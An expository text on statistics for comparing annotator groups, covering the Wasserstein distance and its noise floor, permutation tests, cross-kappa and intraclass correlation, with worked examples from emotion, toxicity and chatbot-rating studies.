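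A real model also makes its own errors, which can add to a difference between groups or cancel part of it. The natural control is to also test the model on new labels from its training group, with as many raters per item as the second group has. If the groups also have similar rating variances, the extra error on the second group is a reasonable estimate of the error caused by changing groups.

### Shifts and reorderings

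Two groups can differ by the same amount in ways that have very different consequences for a model. In this example, the model predicts the training group's underlying averages perfectly:

| Argument | Training group | Stricter group | Group with a different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| D | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The mean absolute error is 0.5 for both of the other groups. For the stricter group, subtracting 0.5 from every prediction removes the error. For the last group, the differences average zero, so subtracting a constant would not help. The model would still rank B above A and D above C, while the group ranks both pairs the opposite way.

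A constant shift is a single number, so a few labels from the new group are enough to estimate it. With 20 items, three ratings per item from different people and the same variance of 0.5, the standard error is √(0.5/60), or about 0.09 points, so the estimate would usually be within 0.2 points of the true shift. For yes/no labels, the equivalent correction is to move the threshold above which the model outputs "toxic". This would be enough in the simulations by Richie and colleagues, where strict and lenient annotators ranked items the same way and differed only in their thresholds.

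If the new group ranks items in a different order, the model must learn which items that group rates higher and which it rates lower. This may be possible if the differences follow a pattern, for instance if crowd workers give more credit to personal stories. But the new labels must then cover enough items with and without such stories, and the team is in effect retraining the model for the new group.

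The study by Xu and colleagues contains an example of each kind, with automatic judges in place of one or both groups. They had a second judge rescore all 3,110 images. It was more lenient, averaging 1.449 against the first judge's 1.150. Its scores showed differences between the methods of producing images that were about a sixth smaller, but it ranked the methods in the same order. A simple rescaling would bring the two judges' averages for the methods close together.

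On 40 new prompts, the first judge scored images made from a short reference description 0.38 points above images made from the generator's own longer plan, but two human annotators put the difference at 0.03. Adding a constant to all the judge's scores would not remove its preference for the first kind of image, because it would raise the scores of both kinds equally.

Comparing the mean absolute error with the correlation between the groups helps distinguish a shift from a reordering, because a constant shift raises the error but leaves the correlation unchanged. But sampling noise also lowers the correlation, so two groups with identical underlying averages would correlate at the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.574, as in WordSim-353, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.80 for the average of three raters and 0.93 for the average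 of ten, and the expected correlation is √(0.80 × 0.93), or about 0.86. An observed correlation of 0.86 would therefore be no evidence of reordering. An observed correlation of 0.60 would imply a correlation of about 0.70 between the underlying averages, and a constant correction could not remove that disagreement.

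## Comparing two groups' ratings with the Wasserstein distance

Two groups can give an item the same average rating and still disagree about it. Suppose experts and students rate an argument from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong). Every expert gives it a 2, while half of the students give it a 1 and the other half a 3. Both averages are 2, but no student gave the same rating as any expert.

The Wasserstein distance does capture this difference. It is the least total movement along the rating scale that turns one group's label distribution into the other's. It is also called the earth mover's distance, because the calculation resembles finding the least work needed to shovel one pile of earth into the shape of another. Here, half of the students are at 1 and must move up one point, and the other half are at 3 and must move down one point, so the distance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 rating point.

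### How to calculate the distance

On an ordered scale, there is no need to search for the cheapest set of moves. Let F(k) be a group's cumulative share at rating k, meaning the share of its members who gave a rating of k or lower. If the scale runs from 1 to K, the distance between groups 1 and 2 is:

W = |F₁(1) − F₂(1)| + |F₁(2) − F₂(2)| + … + |F₁(K − 1) − F₂(K − 1)|

Each term is the share of ratings that must cross one step of the scale. For example, if 50% of students but no experts gave a 1, half of the students' ratings must cross the step between 1 and 2. Everyone's rating is K or lower, so F(K) is 1 for both groups and the difference at K is always 0.

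The table adds a second argument, B, which the students simply rate higher than the experts do:

| Argument and group | Shares rating it 1, 2 and 3 | F(1) | F(2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, experts | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| A, students | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| B, experts | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| B, students | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

For argument A, the distance is |0 − 0.5| + |1 − 0.5| = 1, and the gap in averages is 0. For argument B, the distance is |0.6 − 0.1| + |0.9 − 0.4| = 1, and the gap in averages is also 1.

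Many researchers compute the distance with *wasserstein_distance*, a function in the Python library SciPy. It takes the points of the scale as values and the share of labels at each point as weights. If a user passes the two lists of shares as values instead, the function returns 0 for argument B, because both lists contain the numbers 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

The formula counts every step of the scale equally, whereas ordinal alpha sets the spacing by how often annotators used each rating. Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, recommends the distance only where the spacing between labels is meaningful. If a team thinks the step from "weak" to "average" is twice as large as the one from "average" to "strong", it can multiply the first term by two.

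### Why the distance is never smaller than the gap in averages

A group's average rating equals K − F(1) − F(2) − … − F(K − 1). For the experts on argument B, this is 3 − 0.6 − 0.9 = 1.5. The gap between two groups' averages is therefore the absolute value of the sum of the differences F₁(k) − F₂(k). The Wasserstein distance is the sum of the absolute values of these differences, so it is never smaller than the gap between the averages.

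The two numbers are equal when the differences all have the same sign, as they do for argument B (0.5 and 0.5). For argument A, the differences are −0.5 and 0.5, which cancel in the averages but not in the distance.

The Wasserstein distance and the gap in averages are therefore both worth reporting. The gap measures how much higher one group rates the item overall. Any distance beyond the gap comes from differences in the shape of the distributions, usually because one group is more divided than the other. This matters for transfer between groups because a model that predicts only averages could be exactly right on argument A without showing that the students are split.

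The inequality also holds after averaging over many items, so the mean distance can't be smaller than the mean absolute error between the groups' averages, which is a useful check on published figures. For example, Romberg and colleagues report mean distances of 0.11 to 0.20 and mean absolute errors of 0.43 to 0.75, so the two sets of figures can't both be in rating points.

### Measures that ignore the order of the labels

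Several other common measures compare label distributions without using the order of the labels:

- Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two groups' shares. It equals the share of labels that would have to change.
- The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far each distribution is from an equal mixture of the two, using logarithms.
- Cross-entropy is the average of −log(predicted share) over the labels that people actually chose. It becomes very large when a model gives almost no probability to a label that people often chose.

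Suppose 80% of one group rate an item 1, 10% rate it 2 and 10% rate it 3. The table compares this group with two others, one in which 80% choose 2 and one in which 80% choose 3. In both, 10% choose each of the other ratings. The logarithms are natural.

| Measure | Mostly 1 against mostly 2 | Mostly 1 against mostly 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.31 | 0.31 |
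| Cross-entropy | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.70 | 1.40 |

Only the Wasserstein distance is larger for the groups that are further apart on the scale. Cross-entropy also has the drawback that a perfect prediction doesn't score 0. Predicting the shares 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 exactly gives 0.64, and the minimum differs from item to item.

When labels have no order, as with emotions, total variation is the more natural choice. For yes/no labels, total variation and the Wasserstein distance both equal the gap between the groups' shares of "yes", so either can be used.

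In other cases, the choice of measure can change which model looks best. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with unstated premises, cites evidence of this and therefore reports several measures, each for a different purpose. One tests whether a model is most uncertain about the posts the annotators disagree on.

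### Scoring predicted label distributions

The Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) competition is for systems that learn from data in which annotators disagree. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) describes the third edition, which attracted 15 teams. In one of the two tasks, systems predicted each item's label distribution.

The organisers used the Wasserstein distance for the two datasets with rating scales. For the other two, on irony and on whether one sentence follows from another, they used the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between shares. Earlier editions had used cross-entropy, which the organisers dropped after Rizzi and colleagues showed that it can behave counterintuitively.

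| Dataset | Scale | Raters per item | Best system | Same common distribution for every item | Random prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm in conversation | 1 to 6 | 4 to 6 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 1.543 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 3.350 |

Leonardelli and colleagues point out that the two "best" scores are not directly comparable, because the largest possible distance is 5 points for sarcasm and 10 for the paired questions. Comparing each score with the baseline is more informative. The best system cut the distance by 36% for sarcasm and by 70% for the questions.

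Some of the remaining distance comes from having few raters. Suppose that 50% of the full pool of annotators would rate a reply 1 for sarcasm, 20% would rate it 2, and 10% each would rate it 3, 4 and 5. A system that predicted these shares exactly would still score about 0.67, on average, against four annotators from that pool. A score of 0.746 may therefore be much closer to the best achievable score than it looks.

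However, LeWiDi's systems could do better than a pool-wide prediction, because their input identified each item's annotators and their training data included labels from all of those annotators. For the paired questions, the same four people rated every item, so a system could learn their habits.

*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026), a study of simulated survey answers, corrects for this kind of noise. For each group of respondents, it calculates the total variation expected from a perfect simulator and compares the model's score with that value instead of 0. Without the correction, narrowly defined groups would look harder to simulate just because fewer of their members answered the survey.

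With few raters, the most accurate prediction may not get the best score. Suppose 90% of a group would call a comment toxic and three members label it. A model that correctly predicts 90% has an expected distance of 0.146, but one that predicts 100% has an expected distance of 0.100, because all three raters choose "toxic" 73% of the time. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017) proves that this bias is a general problem when models learn from small samples by minimising the Wasserstein distance. The bias is a serious drawback of scoring by Wasserstein distance against three or four raters when a model is meant to preserve minority views. The Cramér distance removes it by squaring the gaps between cumulative shares.

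### The noise floor

The same problem affects comparisons between two groups of people. Suppose that a population is evenly split between the ratings 0 and 1, and that we draw two raters from it for each of two groups. The groups have identical views by construction. In each group, the share of 1s is 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The two shares are equal in 6 cases out of 16, differ by 0.5 in 8 cases and differ by 1 in 2 cases. The average distance is therefore:

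0.5 × 8/16 + 1 × 2/16 = 0.375

Distances can't be negative, so chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel out. Hung gives the exact formula for any number of raters, which produces these noise floors for an evenly split population:

| Raters in the two groups | Average distance between identical groups |
|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.375 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.313 |
| 3 and 10 | 0.269 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.176 |
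| 20 and 20 | 0.125 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.056 |

The noise floor is usually higher on longer scales because the cumulative shares can differ at more steps. If a population spreads its ratings evenly over a three-point scale, two groups of three raters drawn from it have an average distance of 0.58. Their mean ratings differ by 0.53 on average, so the rest of the distance, which seems to reflect the shape of the distributions, can also be noise. Hung also shows that the problem grows when researchers compare several ratings jointly. Six qualities rated on three-point scales have 729 possible combinations, and the ratings of two small groups will mostly fall on different ones.

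Bootstrapping doesn't solve this. If both experts chose 1 and both students chose 0, resampling within each group always gives the same labels, so the bootstrap interval for the distance runs from 1 to 1. That interval shows no uncertainty, yet two pairs of annotators drawn from the same evenly split population would be a distance of 1 apart one time in eight. Hung lists 14 applications of the distance, mostly in political science. Nine made no allowance for noise, three used bootstrap intervals, and only two compared their results with a noise baseline.

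One of those two baselines came from splitting a group in half at random and measuring the distance between the halves. The halves are smaller than the groups in the real comparison, so this baseline is too high. For two groups of ten raters, each half has five, and the baseline for an evenly split population would be 0.246 instead of 0.176.

### Shuffling group membership

Hung's remedy is to shuffle the group labels, which keeps the group sizes as they are. For a dataset with many items, the test works like this:

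1. Calculate the distance between the two groups for each item, and average over the items.
2. For each item, pool the ratings of both groups and deal them out at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Recalculate the average distance, and repeat the shuffle many times. Hung used 500 shuffles in simulations.
4. Count how many shuffled averages are at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (1 + that count) / (1 + the number of shuffles).

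Suppose again that two experts chose 1 and two students chose 0. There are six ways to assign two of these four ratings to the experts and the other two to the students. Two of them give a distance of 1 and four give 0, so a distance of 1 would occur by chance one time in three, and this item alone doesn't show that the groups differ. If the distance were 1 on each of ten items, with different raters each time, the probability of this happening by chance would be (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049.

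The shuffling must stay within each item. Otherwise, ratings of a strong argument would mix with ratings of a weak one, and the shuffled groups would differ for reasons unrelated to their raters. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests AI agents for discrimination using matched versions of the same profile, shuffles within each matched set for a similar reason. It also warns against statistics that shuffling cannot change. For example, the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a set is the same no matter how the labels are shuffled, so a test based on it would always return a p-value of 1.

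The excess distance, as Hung calls it, is the real distance minus the average shuffled distance. It is a helpful description but not an estimate of the true difference. In the example with four raters, the excess is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, but the true distance would be 1 if all experts would choose 1 and all students 0.

In Hung's simulations, the test had a false positive rate of 4.4% to 5.1%, close to the intended 5%. It detected a shift of one tenth of the range in 83% of cases, but a slight increase in polarisation in only 8%. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that two groups are equally polarised.

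A more serious difficulty is that the same people may rate many items. If the same two experts and two students rated all ten items, shuffling each item separately still gives a p-value of 1 in 59,049, but the data contain the views of only four people. The alternative is to shuffle people between the groups, keeping each person's ratings together. There are only six ways to divide four people into an expert pair and a student pair, and the p-value returns to one in three.

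*GRASP* (2023), a method for measuring agreement within and between demographic groups, shuffles people's demographic profiles because ratings by the same person are not independent. Shuffling profiles is the safer test for drawing conclusions about experts in general, but it needs more people. With three experts and three students, the p-value cannot fall below 0.1, however many items they rate.

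### Direction and systematic disagreement

The signed gap, such as the students' average rating minus the experts', shows which group rates an item higher. Even a large Wasserstein distance doesn't, because it stays the same if the groups swap ratings. If the students rate most items higher, most gaps will be positive. If there were no true difference between the groups and every item had different raters, at least 15 of 20 non-zero gaps would have the same sign only about 4% of the time.

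But signed gaps can average zero when the groups rank items differently, and the Wasserstein distance can also fail to show this disagreement if researchers pool ratings across comments. Suppose students rate one comment 3 and another 1 for toxicity, while crowd workers do the opposite. The distance is 2 for each comment. Pooling the ratings of both comments first would give a distance of 0, because each group has given one 1 and one 3. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) demonstrate the same effect in a simulation and advise researchers never to pool ratings across comments.

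To find out whether such differences recur, a team can randomly split each group's raters in half and calculate every item's signed gap once from each half. If the gaps are only noise, the two sets will be uncorrelated. If students consistently favour certain arguments, the same items will tend to have positive gaps in both sets. A constant shift doesn't affect this correlation, so the check complements the average signed gap.

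*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) looks for recurring patterns in individual annotators by shuffling their identities within each item. Of 20 features of the annotators' written explanations for their labels, 15 in one dataset and 18 in the other differed between annotators by more than expected from the shuffled data. The method could also show whether a group's apparent pattern comes from one unusual member.

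Even a distance well above the noise floor may not reflect different views. If every expert rates an argument 2 and careless crowd workers choose 1, 2 and 3 at random, the distance is 0.67, although the workers have expressed no view. Comparing the variances shows which group's ratings are more spread out, and having people label the same items twice helps to show whether carelessness is the reason.

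Researchers who test items one by one must also allow for the number of tests. At the 5% level, 300 items with no true difference could produce up to 15 false alarms on average. More raters per item also help. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that their own measure, which attributes polarised ratings to particular groups, became more reliable with more raters per item but improved little beyond about 20.

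## Replication studies that give the same items to different annotators

If students label one batch of comments and crowd workers label another, a difference between their labels could come from the people or from the comments. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which covers arguments with unstated premises, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches labelled under the same guidelines. The paper attributes most of this range to who labelled each batch, which may well be right, since the topics did not differ. But the batches contained different texts, and a batch with more clear-cut cases would also have had a higher alpha.

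In a replication, another set of annotators labels the same items with the same instructions. Apart from chance, any difference between the two sets of labels then comes from who did the labelling, as long as nothing else changes. If crowd workers get a shortened version of the experts' guidelines, for example, the comparison mixes the effect of the people with the effect of the instructions.

At least two members of each group also need to label each item. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents labelled social influence techniques in dialogues, with one person from each group labelling each dialogue. Alpha was 0.319 before the main round of labelling and 0.327 after it. Both figures compare only labels from different groups, so we can't tell whether two psychologists would have agreed more than a psychologist and a parent.

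### Cross-kappa

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, introduced a measure of agreement between two groups called cross-kappa:

κₓ = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between a label from one group and a label from the other on the same item. Dₑ is the same average taken over pairs of labels from any items. Cross-kappa equals Cohen's kappa when each group supplies one categorical label per item. The groups can have different numbers of raters, and some labels can be missing.

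Suppose that 80% of students would call each of 50 comments toxic, and 20% would call each of another 50 toxic. Chance agreement is 50% and, as in the earlier 80/20 example, two students have a kappa of 0.36. Among crowd workers, the shares are 95% and 5% for the same two sets of comments, so two workers have a kappa of 0.81. A student and a worker agree with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, so cross-kappa is (0.77 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.54.

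The two groups have the same majority label for every comment, but cross-kappa is far below 1 because a student who disagrees with the student majority will usually disagree with the workers too. Disagreement within a group therefore lowers its agreement with every other group, even one with the same majority labels.

Normalised cross-kappa corrects for this by dividing by the square root of the product of the two within-group agreements:

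normalised κₓ = κₓ / √(κ₁ × κ₂)

For the students and workers, this is 0.54 / √(0.36 × 0.81) = 1. The table adds a case in which the groups have opposite majorities on a quarter of the comments, spread evenly over the two sets of 50:

| Groups | Within students | Within workers | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same majorities, both groups split 80/20 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1 |
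| Same majorities, workers split 95/5 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Workers split 95/5, opposite majorities on a quarter of comments | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.5 |

Cross-kappa is lower in the first row than in the second, although the annotator groups have the same majority opinion in both. Only normalised cross-kappa separates these two rows from the third.

Cross-kappa is roughly the correlation between the two groups' underlying averages multiplied by √(κ₁ × κ₂), where κ₁ and κ₂ are the kappas within each group. Apart from sampling error, it therefore can't exceed √(κ₁ × κ₂). Dividing cross-kappa by √(κ₁ × κ₂) corrects for noise in the same way as the correction for correlations between average ratings that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904.

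For yes/no labels, normalised cross-kappa equals that correlation exactly if both groups use "toxic" equally often. If one group is stricter, normalised cross-kappa is somewhat lower than the correlation. For example, if one group labels 30% of items toxic and the other 67%, it is about 0.76 times the correlation. A low value can therefore come partly from a difference in strictness, so the groups' rates should appear beside it.

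Because the ceiling depends on both groups, members of a divided group can agree with outsiders more than with each other. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 comments that crowd workers had already labelled for hate speech. The expert's average kappa with individual workers was 0.65, while the workers' average kappa with each other was 0.47. If the expert and the workers had the same underlying view, the reliability of the expert's labels would be 0.65² / 0.47, or about 0.90. That is plausible for a careful specialist, but it can't be checked with only one expert. The 0.47 also comes from all 1,200 comments in the evaluation set, which may have been harder or easier to label than the expert's 120.

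*GRASP* divides agreement within a demographic group by the group's agreement with everyone else. In one dataset, raters aged 30 to 50 had an agreement of 0.089 with each other and 0.104 with other ages, a ratio of about 0.85. These raters agreed no more with people of their own age than with others, so their low agreement with other ages is not by itself evidence of a generation gap.

### Facial expressions in three cities

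Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo applied cross-kappa to about 4 million judgements of facial expressions in videos. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur used the same platform and form, with yes/no boxes for 30 emotions and one for "unsure". The 4 million judgements count each box separately and come from about 127,000 completed forms. At most two raters per city judged each video.

Three comparisons from the data illustrate how the measures work together:

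| Emotion and cities | Within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.515 and 0.518 | 0.471 | 0.91 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.449 and 0.636 | −0.034 | −0.06 |
| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.121 and 0.117 | 0.082 | 0.69 |

Raters agreed on sadness almost as well with people in the other city as with people in their own, so their judgments of sadness did not depend much on where they lived.

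For contentment, raters in each city agreed reasonably well among themselves but no better than chance with raters in the other city. The two groups marked largely unrelated sets of videos, but someone who checked only the within-city kappas would have thought both datasets reasonably reliable. The slightly negative cross-kappa is probably estimation error, as Wong and colleagues suggest, rather than a sign that one city saw contentment where the other saw its absence.

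The low cross-kappa for awe, 0.082, mostly reflects disagreement among individuals rather than a difference between the cities. Two raters in the same city barely agreed about awe either, so the cross-kappa could have been at most about 0.12. More raters would make the similarity between the cities easier to see. If ten people in each city had judged every video, their averages would have reliabilities of about 0.58 and 0.57 by the Spearman-Brown formula, and the two cities' averages would correlate at about 0.39.

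The disagreement over contentment was specific to Kuala Lumpur. The normalised cross-kappa for that label was 0.85 between Mexico City and Budapest but −0.04 between Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. For "neutral" and "ecstasy", it was above 0.6 between Mexico City and Budapest and no more than 0.1 between either city and Kuala Lumpur. Of all 31 labels, 19 had a value above 0.8 between Mexico City and Budapest, 14 between Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur, and only six between Kuala Lumpur and Budapest.

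This difference may reflect local labelling conventions as well as cultural differences in how people interpret faces. Kuala Lumpur also had the highest within-city kappa for all 31 labels. For contemplation it was 0.745, compared with 0.051 in Mexico City and 0.120 in Budapest. Shared guidance, such as a supervisor's advice on when to tick "contemplation" or "neutral", could raise agreement in this way. Wong and colleagues warn that much higher agreement in one pool can be a sign of collusion or oversimplified guidelines. Average pay also differed, at $12 an hour in Mexico City, $20 in Budapest and $14 in Kuala Lumpur. A replication can establish that the two pools differ, but the difference may come from anything the project did differently in each city.

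The sets of videos labelled in each city also overlapped only partly. Of the 38,499 videos, raters in Mexico City labelled 22,955, raters in Budapest 27,666 and raters in Kuala Lumpur 13,422. If the within-city kappas were calculated on each city's full set, some of the differences between them may be due to differences in the videos.

Normalised cross-kappa becomes unreliable when agreement within a group is close to zero, because its denominator is then small and uncertain. For shame, the within-city kappas were 0.019 in Mexico City and 0.126 in Budapest, which gave a normalised figure of 2.15, even though a correlation can't exceed 1. The figure of 0.69 for awe deserves some caution for the same reason. It would be 0.54 if both within-city kappas were really 0.15, and 0.91 if they were 0.09. Wong and colleagues did not report confidence intervals and list them as future work.

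### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

Large differences can also occur within one profession. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four AI models to invented messages about mental health problems. They rated eight qualities of each reply from 1 to 5, with a written description of every point on the scale. Before starting, they practised together and discussed their differences for 90 minutes.

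Jafari and colleagues measured agreement mainly by intraclass correlation. This divides the variance of the ratings into a part due to differences between replies, a part due to some raters being stricter than others, and a remainder that includes inconsistency and differences of opinion about particular replies:

ICC = V(replies) / (V(replies) + V(raters) + V(remainder))

If these variances are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the intraclass correlation is 0.30. Another version, which measures consistency, leaves V(raters) out of the denominator and gives 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both versions, because a higher value for consistency indicates that the raters differ in strictness. The psychiatrists' published figures all use the first version, which counts differences in strictness as disagreement.

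For single ratings, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 0.40 is the conventional minimum for "fair" agreement. The table gives five of the eight qualities:

| Quality | ICC, one rater | ICC, mean of three | Alpha | Average rating by A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 3.82, 3.54, 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 4.33, 3.96, 4.78 |
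| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 4.32, 3.94, 4.73 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 4.19, 3.65, 2.94 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 3.94, 3.72, 3.54 |

The psychiatrists' ratings differed most on boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply states the chatbot's limits and when to seek professional help. Psychiatrist A's average was 1.69 points higher than C's, and C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2.

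Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha for boundaries as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, others systematically scored low. But a constant difference in strictness can produce a negative alpha on its own. Suppose two raters give every reply a 4 and a third gives every reply a 2. Two ratings of the same reply then differ 0.67 of the time. Two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool differ only 0.44 of the time, because they may come from the same rater. Alpha is 1 − 0.67 / 0.44, or −0.5, although no two raters ranked the replies in opposite orders. The small positive intraclass correlation for boundaries also suggests that the psychiatrists' rankings agreed slightly.

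In interviews after the rating, C reported giving a high grade only if a reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A accepted a reply if it suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Overall, A put avoiding harm first, B cared most about whether a reply would encourage someone to seek help, and C stressed the user's cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects different clinical philosophies and that neither averaging nor further discussion would resolve it.

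The interviews are good evidence that C followed a consistent rule, but weaker evidence that the rule came from a clinical philosophy. On the written scale, a 4 required a "clear role statement", and a 2 described a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. C's demand for an explicit statement is arguably the more literal reading. A sentence saying whether a suggestion to see a doctor counts as a role statement might have removed much of the gap, just as detailed guidelines raised agreement in the hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues. It would not have settled what a chatbot ought to tell a distressed person, but the psychiatrists would all have been answering the same question.

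The harm ratings also cast doubt on whether C was the strictest judge. C gave the highest average scores on both harm scales. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that C saw the most harm, but a 5 means "no foreseeable harm" on the severity scale and no harmful content on the likelihood scale. If C used the scales as written, C considered the replies less harmful than A and B did, but weaker on empathy and boundaries. C would then be stricter on some qualities and more lenient on others, so no single correction for strictness would bring C's ratings into line with the others.

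Low agreement matters most where a wrong reply could be dangerous. The three psychiatrists' ratings differed most for replies about hallucinations, suicidal thoughts and self-harm, where they were on average 0.57 to 0.60 points from the mean of the three, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention-deficit disorder. The difference between suicidal thoughts and attention-deficit disorder was statistically significant, but small compared with the 1.69-point gap between A and C on boundaries.

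Three raters are enough to show that qualified experts can differ widely and in a consistent direction, but too few to describe psychiatrists in general. A safety team that hired only A would have received very different labels for boundaries from a team that hired only C. If we treat the three as a random sample of the profession, a 95% confidence interval for psychiatrists' average boundaries rating runs from 0.9 to 5.4, which is wider than the scale. The published interval for the intraclass correlation on boundaries, 0.051 to 0.123, presumably reflects only the choice of replies.

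The psychiatrists also didn't rate any reply twice, so we don't know how consistent each one was. This matters less for boundaries, where C's ratings were so uniform, than for a quality like active listening, where the averages were close and the remaining disagreement could come from individual psychiatrists being inconsistent.

### When low agreement is mostly error

The explanation was very different when Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) relabelled data on factual consistency for *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*. Annotators had to decide whether a generated text agreed with its source. In one item, the source has David born "with his twin Charles", while the generated text has "his twin father Charles". The original label was "consistent", which hardly anyone would defend after a second look.

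Two of the researchers served as experts and independently labelled 222 items on which the original label conflicted with a language model's prediction. Their kappa rose from 0.486 to 0.851 after they discussed the items on which they differed. In 69% of the changes, an expert switched from "consistent" to "inconsistent", typically because the other had noticed a contradiction that the first had missed. The corrected labels implied error rates of 6% to 21% in the samples from the four original datasets.

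Agreement naturally rises after a discussion, and it can rise just because one expert persuades the other. Here, either expert could point to the words that contradicted the source. The psychiatrists had no such way to show that a reply deserved a 4 for boundaries. A rise is therefore strong evidence of earlier error only if the discussion turns up something both people can check.

Three crowd workers also labelled each of 400 items, and their kappa was 0.074, close to chance, even after Nahum and colleagues had rejected 49% of submissions, often because the required explanation was meaningless or copied. Of the items that all three workers called consistent, 38% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels. Comparing these workers with the experts would show a wide gap, but mostly because the workers missed details, so we could not use it to tell whether they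 have a different idea of consistency.

These workers needed only 50 approved jobs and an approval rate of 97%. For SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries rated from 1 to 5, the crowd workers had at least 10,000 approved jobs. Their alpha was 0.496, not far below the experts' 0.584, but Nahum and colleagues found almost no correlation between the crowd's ratings and the experts'. As with contentment in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur, members of each group agreed fairly well with one another but not with the other group.

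Nahum and colleagues conclude that the crowd's ratings were poor. That may be correct, since rating a summary's factual consistency requires careful checking. But the workers' agreement with each other was 0.496, so they were responding to something in common, perhaps fluent writing or the length of the summary. To find out what, a researcher would have to look at the summaries that the crowd liked and the experts did not. It's impossible to tell from agreement figures alone whether either group is mistaken.

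Annotators can also differ in their threshold for applying a label. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) had three annotators judge whether each of 150 texts expressed stigma. The annotator who was new to the project marked 66.7% of the texts, while the two experienced annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. The new annotator agreed with them on only 54% and 55% of texts, respectively. Even if the new annotator had marked every text that either of them did, agreement could not have exceeded 63% and 58%, so the different thresholds account for most of the disagreement. The team discussed the cases and revised its rules, especially for separating texts that express stigma from texts that discuss it.

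The new annotator was a doctoral student who replaced a professor, but a single replacement is not evidence that students and professors label differently. Practice can also narrow a gap between groups. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, non-experts initially marked an average of 0.62 more influence techniques per text than experts. When the same people relabelled the same texts weeks later, the gap fell to 0.22.

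Replication studies can also check whether different groups disagree over the same items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* gave the same political texts and instructions to three doctoral students, 165 crowd workers and 13 language models. The crowd workers and the models disagreed among themselves more often on texts that also divided the students. This suggests that some texts, or the rules for coding them, are ambiguous for everyone, since differences between the groups wouldn't explain why the same texts divide each group. Rewriting an unclear set of rules also raised agreement among people. But the better models agreed with the students much more than the crowd workers did, so ambiguity doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

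### Agreement with the majority label by background

Many datasets have no separate replications but record who the annotators were. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, used three such datasets to ask whose views the majority label represents. They calculated Cohen's kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority labels for the same items.

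Many annotators agreed poorly with the majority. Kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 annotators who labelled comments for disgust, and for about a third of the 1,481 people who labelled texts for positive or negative sentiment. Some of them may have been careless, but whatever the reason for their disagreement, a model trained on the majority label will often predict labels they didn't choose.

The sentiment data also included the annotators' backgrounds. Prabhakaran and colleagues found that White annotators agreed with the majority label more than Black annotators did, with average kappas of 0.42 and 0.37, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Political moderates averaged 0.42, conservatives 0.40 and liberals 0.38, but these differences were not significant, and neither was the difference between men and women.

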